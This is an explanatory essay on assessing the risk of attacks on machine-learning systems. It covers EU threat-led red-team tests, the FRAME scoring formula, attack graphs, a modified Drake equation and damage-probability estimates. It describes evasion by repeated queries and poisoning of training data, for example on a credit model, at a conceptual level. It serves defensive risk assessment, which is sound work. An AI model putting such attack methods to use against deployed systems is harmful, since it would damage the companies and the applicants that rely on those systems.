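Banks in the EU already have to undergo a kind of simulated attack that starts from evidence about real attackers. The European Central Bank published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes them compulsory for financial institutions that the authorities select, generally at least once every three years. A test runs roughly like this:

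1. The bank and the authority agree on which critical functions to test, such as payments. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test.
2. An outside intelligence firm studies which groups are attacking similar institutions and how they work. It proposes scenarios, and the control team selects at least three.
3. Testers imitate these groups against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while the bank's defenders believe that any attack they notice is real.
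4. Afterwards, the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix what they found.

Testers use the threat intelligence to choose which attacks to try, without having to estimate how likely an attack is. This avoids false precision and focuses limited testing time on methods criminals are known to use. The test also covers the bank's staff and ordinary software.

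Intelligence reports, however, have the same gaps as incident collections. If no known group has poisoned a credit model, or if nobody noticed when one did, the intelligence firm has no reason to propose that attack. The rules partly address this by allowing one of the selected scenarios to be forward-looking and even fictional, with no group known to have carried it out. TIBER-EU originally called this "scenario X". It is optional, so a bank can complete its test without trying any attack that lacks a precedent.

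A bank could also combine a known method with a new goal. If the intelligence firm reports that a criminal group steals employees' passwords to make fraudulent payments, the testers could use the same method to get in and then see whether they can change the labels in the credit model's training data. They should not let a live model learn from false labels, because this would harm real applicants. Instead, they could mark a few records harmlessly, check whether these reach the next training set, and retrain a copy of the model on poisoned data. If the testers get stuck at an early stage, the control team can give them the access they lack so they can test the later stages. The report must then state this clearly, because a success that began with a supplied password does not show how hard it is to steal one.

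Threat-led tests are less suited to attacks by applicants, because intelligence firms follow criminal groups and hostile states, not thousands of unconnected people who each understate their living costs. The bank's own fraud investigators and rechecked loan files are better sources of scenarios for these attacks. They can also provide a count of the attacks, which an intelligence report cannot.

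## Formulas that score the risk of an attack

A company with no count of past attacks on its AI system still has to decide which attacks to defend against first. Several research teams have proposed formulas to help with this decision. Each formula combines ratings of an attack, such as how difficult it is and how much harm it would do, into one score. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents one of the most detailed formulas. It covers nearly 80 attacks, and its users need to know their own system but not the research on attacking it.

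### From questionnaire to score

To use FRAME, the system's owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and then answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how much harm would come from a particular result, such as a wrong answer on one input or a leak of training data. Eighteen cover the system's protections and what the attacker can do, such as how easily they could alter the training data. The last four cover the type of model, its task, its data and its field. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. FRAME converts the answers about harm and protection into numbers from 0 to 1.

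A ready-made table then links each attack to the factors it depends on. Submitting one version of an input after another to see which gets the desired decision depends on four factors: how easily the attacker can submit inputs, how much of the model's answer they see, whether the company checks incoming data, and whether it designs the model's input features by hand. One way of poisoning the training data depends on eight factors. FRAME also rules out some attacks by scoring them zero, such as a white-box attack when the attacker doesn't have a full view of the model.

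The success rates come from research papers published since 2010. ChatGPT-4o extracted the rates, and the team checked 50 records by hand, rating their accuracy at 0.8 on average. FRAME searches for experiments that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count for more.

Suppose a company wants to score a trial-and-error attack on its CV-ranking software, in which an applicant submits different versions of a CV and watches which ones lead to an interview. With invented ratings, the calculation goes like this:

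1. **Feasibility.** Submitting a CV is very easy (1), the applicant sees only the decision (0.5), the company makes basic checks (0.5), and it designs no features by hand (1). The product is 0.25.
2. **Rescaling.** FRAME takes logarithms and stretches the results so that the easiest attack on this system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. If the easiest has a product of 0.5 and the hardest 0.005, this attack gets (ln 0.25 − ln 0.005) / (ln 0.5 − ln 0.005) ≈ 0.85.
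3. **Likelihood.** Similar attacks in the literature succeeded 60% of the time, so the likelihood is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51.
4. **Score.** The harm is high (0.8), so the score is 10 × 0.51 × 0.8 ≈ 4.1 out of 10.

If the attack also had a physical version, such as an altered object in front of a camera, FRAME would combine the two likelihoods, L₁ and L₂, as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

The last step needed a correction because the printed formula for impact would give a harmless attack the highest score. It multiplies together (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so a severity of 0.8 would give an impact of 0.2 and a score of 1.0. According to the accompanying text, impact rises with severity, so the team probably meant one minus that product, which gives 0.8 here. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should check this first.

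The 0.51 includes no estimate of how many applicants will try the attack, so it is not the probability that an attack will occur. It also cannot be the chance that one attempt works, because step 2 converted feasibility into a position between the easiest and hardest attacks on the list.

### A scale that moves with the system

Because of the rescaling in step 2, the score does not fall when every attack becomes harder by the same factor. Suppose the company improves its defences so much that every product falls to a tenth of its former value. The product is now 0.05 for the easiest attack, 0.0005 for the hardest and 0.025 for the trial-and-error attack. The rescaled value is still 0.85 and the score is still 4.1.

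For the same reason, a score of 6 on one system and 4 on another does not show which system is at greater risk. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company with several models could merge the models' results into one list, ordered by severity. In that list, the easiest attack on a well-protected model would get the same feasibility, 1, as the easiest attack on an open one.

The rescaling also depends on a small number that FRAME adds to each product to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the easiest attack has a product of 0.5 and two others have 0.05 and 0, the attack with 0.05 scores 0.63 when the small number is 0.001 and 0.82 when it is 0.000001, even though the system is the same.

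Another problem with multiplying the factors is that the score depends partly on how finely the table divides an attack's requirements. If every factor is rated 0.5, an attack that depends on four of them scores 0.06 before rescaling, and one that depends on eight scores 0.004. A lower score makes sense when an attack has more requirements, but splitting "checks on incoming data" into a check of the file and a check of its contents would also make the attack look harder, even though the company had changed nothing.

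### Six systems and two groups of judges

The team tried FRAME on six working systems. The developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, saw the highest-ranked attacks, and said whether they agreed that these were the most significant risks. Three specialists in attacks on AI then read the system descriptions and FRAME's results, discussed them, and jointly rated the accuracy of each ranking out of 10. The table shows these ratings beside FRAME's score for the trial-and-error attack.

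| System | Score of the trial-and-error attack | Specialists' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | 5.984 | 9 |
| Email security filter | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | 5.542 | 10 |
| Ranking of product photographs | 7.48 | 8 |
| Control of satellite beams | 7.389 | 10 |
| Relevance of products in a search | 5.984 | 8 |

The average rating is 9, and the owners agreed with FRAME every time, though for the photographs they confirmed only the top three attacks. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the owners had supplied the severity ratings, so an owner who rated wrong answers as very harmful was likely to see them near the top and agree. The specialists saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and they gave one joint answer, which hides any disagreement among them. Nobody compared FRAME with a simpler method or a shuffled list. In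 a stronger test, each specialist would have ranked the attacks without seeing the results.

Even perfect agreement with specialists would show only that FRAME reproduces their beliefs. If they overestimate the risk of an attack because they have read many papers about it, a formula built on those papers may also score it too high. Shapira and colleagues did not use incident data. The owner of the email filter could test the scores against events by recording for a year which attacks reached it and which succeeded, then checking whether the high-scoring ones caused more trouble.

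The specialists found that the questionnaire lacks a question about how many queries an attacker can make, although the trial-and-error attack, which ranked first on five of the six systems, may need hundreds. They also gave the fifth-ranked attack on the search system an average relevance of only 2 out of 10, so an attack in the top five does not always deserve attention.

### Success rates from the laboratory

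In the table, the email filter and the photograph ranker both score 7.48, while the review scorer and the product search both score 5.984, which is exactly 80% of 7.48. The simplest explanation is that the attack was the easiest one on all four systems, that FRAME used a success rate of 74.8% each time, and that the owners rated the harm as 1 for the first two systems and 0.8 for the other two. If so, FRAME may have found no close matches for either the email filter or the photograph ranker and used the same broad average for both, even though they do very different tasks.

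Published success rates also tend to come from conditions that favour the attacker. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tested a poisoning attack on a traffic-sign model by tampering with half of its training data. The model had no defences, because they wanted to measure the greatest possible damage, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. That is a reasonable worst case, but few attackers control half of a training set. A company that multiplied such a result by a rating of how easily an attacker can alter the training data would still overstate the risk from an attacker who could easily alter 1% of the data but no more. Laboratory conditions also matter, since methods that had often worked in the laboratory rarely fooled real cars in the road tests by Wang and colleagues.

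FRAME's example of a defence counts the attack's success rate twice. To show the effect of adversarial training on the review scorer, FRAME multiplies the old score by the 30% success rate that remained after training, which gives 5.984 × 0.3 ≈ 1.8. But the old score already included a success rate. If that rate was 74.8%, replacing it with 30% gives 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.748 = 2.4. With a score of 1.8, the company would overestimate the effect of the training.

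### Attack graphs

FRAME scores each attack separately, but a real attacker may have to break into a server before reaching the training data. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) include these earlier steps in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They extended MulVAL, a program that draws an attack graph from a description of a network and its known flaws. An attack graph maps the routes an attacker could take to reach a goal.

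Eight specialists rated attacks on AI by comparing requirements and effects in pairs, which is easier than ranking dozens at once. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the training set or to manipulate what a sensor measures, and by how much. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Poisoning received a fairly low severity score despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

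The risk of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, multiplied by the impact. Bitton and colleagues give an example with two routes to a wrong prediction:

- **Evasion.** The attacker sends queries to the public prediction service until a crafted input works. This step has a medium rating, which becomes 0.61, and the impact is 0.33. The risk is 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20.
- **Poisoning.** The attacker breaks into the web server (0.71), uses a flaw in the database to reach the training data (0.61) and poisons the model (0.35). The impact is 0.66, so the risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10.

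The company should therefore deal with evasion first. The method's advantage is that it covers the model and the surrounding software together. An engineer can also see that repairing the web server would cut off the second route without changing the model.

The probabilities are less convincing. Bitton and colleagues score attacks on models with the values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 from CVSS, a common system for scoring software flaws. In CVSS, these are weights for how complicated a flaw is to exploit, not measurements of how often attackers succeed. The paper's printed rule assigns 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, but its example does the opposite. Under the printed rule, the poisoning route would score 0.203 and the evasion route 0.201, so poisoning would rank first.

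### When new labels change the order

This sensitivity is a general problem with multiplying ratings that express only an order. "High" is more than "medium" and "medium" is more than "low", but the ratings don't specify by how much. Suppose a company scores them as 3, 2 and 1. Attack A has medium feasibility and medium harm (2 and 2), and attack B has low feasibility and high harm (1 and 3).

| Scale for low, medium, high | Attack A | Attack B | Higher risk |
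|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | A |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | B |

Attack A is the priority under the first scale and attack B under the second, even though both scales put the words in the same order and nobody's assessment of either attack has changed.

The same thing happens to the two routes in the attack graph. If low, medium and high become 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the impacts stay the same, evasion scores 0.8 × 0.33 ≈ 0.26 and poisoning scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.66 ≈ 0.29. Poisoning overtakes evasion because raising the values of the ratings affects its score three times and evasion's only once.

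Measured success rates can be multiplied. If 61% of attempts at one step succeed, and 35% of those also succeed at the next, then about 21% get through both. The 61% is a measurement, so nobody can choose to make it 80%, as they could with a number assigned to a rating. FRAME mixes the two kinds of number, since its success rates come from experiments but its feasibility comes from answers such as "easy" and "hard". Adding ratings instead of multiplying them leaves the same problem, as the effort points for vehicles showed.

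Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not express an attacker's effort as a single value, because it included seconds of computing time, megabytes of memory and a number of steps. They report these measures separately, along with the damage. This is less convenient for a manager who wants a list, but a reader can see that one attack is quick and needs expensive hardware, while another is slow and runs on cheap hardware.

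### An equation borrowed from astronomy

None of these scores estimates how many attacks will succeed. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, set out to estimate exactly that. The astronomer Frank Drake's equation starts with the number of stars that form each year, multiplies it by a series of fractions, such as the share of stars with planets, and then by the number of years for which a civilisation sends out signals. The result is the number of civilisations we might detect. The modified version is

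N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of successful attacks on a model. R stands for the size of the organisation behind it, which the team measures by counting the authors of the paper that introduced the model. The next five factors describe whether the model is public, how large it is, how well it performs, how good its training data is, and how freely people can query it. L is the number of years since its release. For T5, a language model from Google, the calculation is

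N = 9 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 14.4

BERT, an earlier Google model, gets 3.6, largely because its paper had four authors instead of nine.

Drake's equation produces a number of civilisations because it begins with a number of stars per year. The modified equation contains no rate of attacks, so its product cannot be a number of attacks. If the team had measured L in months, the same model would have had an N of 172.8. Some factors also seem to change the result in the wrong direction, since better training data raises the predicted number of attacks. Kalin and colleagues report that performance is the factor most closely correlated with N, but they calculated N from performance, and for only seven models. They did not compare any estimate with recorded attacks.

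The equation is described as a heuristic, and it is more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation. It includes a model's popularity, which FRAME leaves out and which probably affects how many people attack the model. But a company would learn more by writing down evidence about each factor than by multiplying the factors.

### Attacks that work and go unnoticed

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, estimate something narrower and easier to interpret. Given that someone attacks, they ask how likely it is that an altered input both fools the model and escapes detection:

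probability of damage = P(the attack works) × P(nobody notices, given that it works)

The second factor has to refer to successful attacks, just as the lender's phone call had to be tested on applications that had already got past the model.

For each image, the tester runs several attacks and keeps the smallest change that fools the model, assuming that attackers prefer changes that are hard to see. People then inspect a sample of altered images to measure how often they miss changes of each size. Suppose attacks work on 80 of 100 images. A tiny change is enough for 50 of them, and inspectors miss such changes 90% of the time. The other 30 need a larger change, which inspectors miss 20% of the time. The probability of damage is (50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2) / 100 = 51%.

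Unlike FRAME's 0.51, this 51% can be used to estimate how many attacks will succeed. If attackers submit 200 such images a year, about 102 should get through. The company can also reuse the inspectors' results when it updates its model, provided that the chance of noticing an alteration depends only on its size. That assumption is plausible for photographs but not for CVs, where an applicant can hide a whole paragraph in white text.

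The method also removes the need for an arbitrary limit on the size of changes, because it weights each change by its chance of going unnoticed. Tests of image models often count only changes below a fixed size, and the choice of limit can affect which model looks safer. Klemenc and Trittenbach compared four image classifiers on 200 images. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to 2 out of 255, 16% of attacks succeeded against Engstrom-Robust and 20% against Rice-Overfit. With changes of up to 8, the figures were 48% and 42%.

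Nobody inspected the images in this experiment. The team instead assumed that a detector would be about as sensitive to changes as the four models were on average. The scores were 0.76 for an ordinary model and 0.44, 0.43 and 0.33 for three that their developers had trained to resist attack. They average 0.49. When every attack succeeds once the change is large enough, as happened here, the assumption forces the average to about 0.5, however good or bad the models are. The scores can therefore help a company choose among these four models, but the 0.76 does not mean that 76% of attacks would cause damage.

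### Using a ranking anyway

A defender of these methods can reply that a team with time to fix only two weaknesses this month needs a ranking, even an imprecise one. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) describes the pairwise method used by Bitton and colleagues as suited to finding the best option, not to producing precise scores. A written procedure gives the same ranking to anyone who enters the same ratings. It also makes people consider attacks they might have forgotten, and records why they ranked one above another.

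This is a good reply as long as the ranking of the attacks does not depend on the choice of scale. If attack A is at least as feasible, as successful and as harmful as attack B, and the formula gives both the same number of ratings, then A scores at least as high as B on every scale that keeps the rating words in order. If A is easier but B is more harmful, the company can recalculate with two or three other scales. If the ranking changes, as it did for evasion and poisoning, the company should treat the attacks as tied and choose between them for some other reason. For example, it might as well repair a web server first, because that is routine work.

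Ranking attacks by score does not show whether a defence is worth buying. Suppose the top-ranked attack costs a lender $10,000 each time it succeeds, and a defence that stops it costs $50,000. If the attack succeeds six times a year, the defence pays for itself within a year. If it succeeds once in ten years, the lender would be better off accepting the loss. The attack could have the same score and rank first in both cases.
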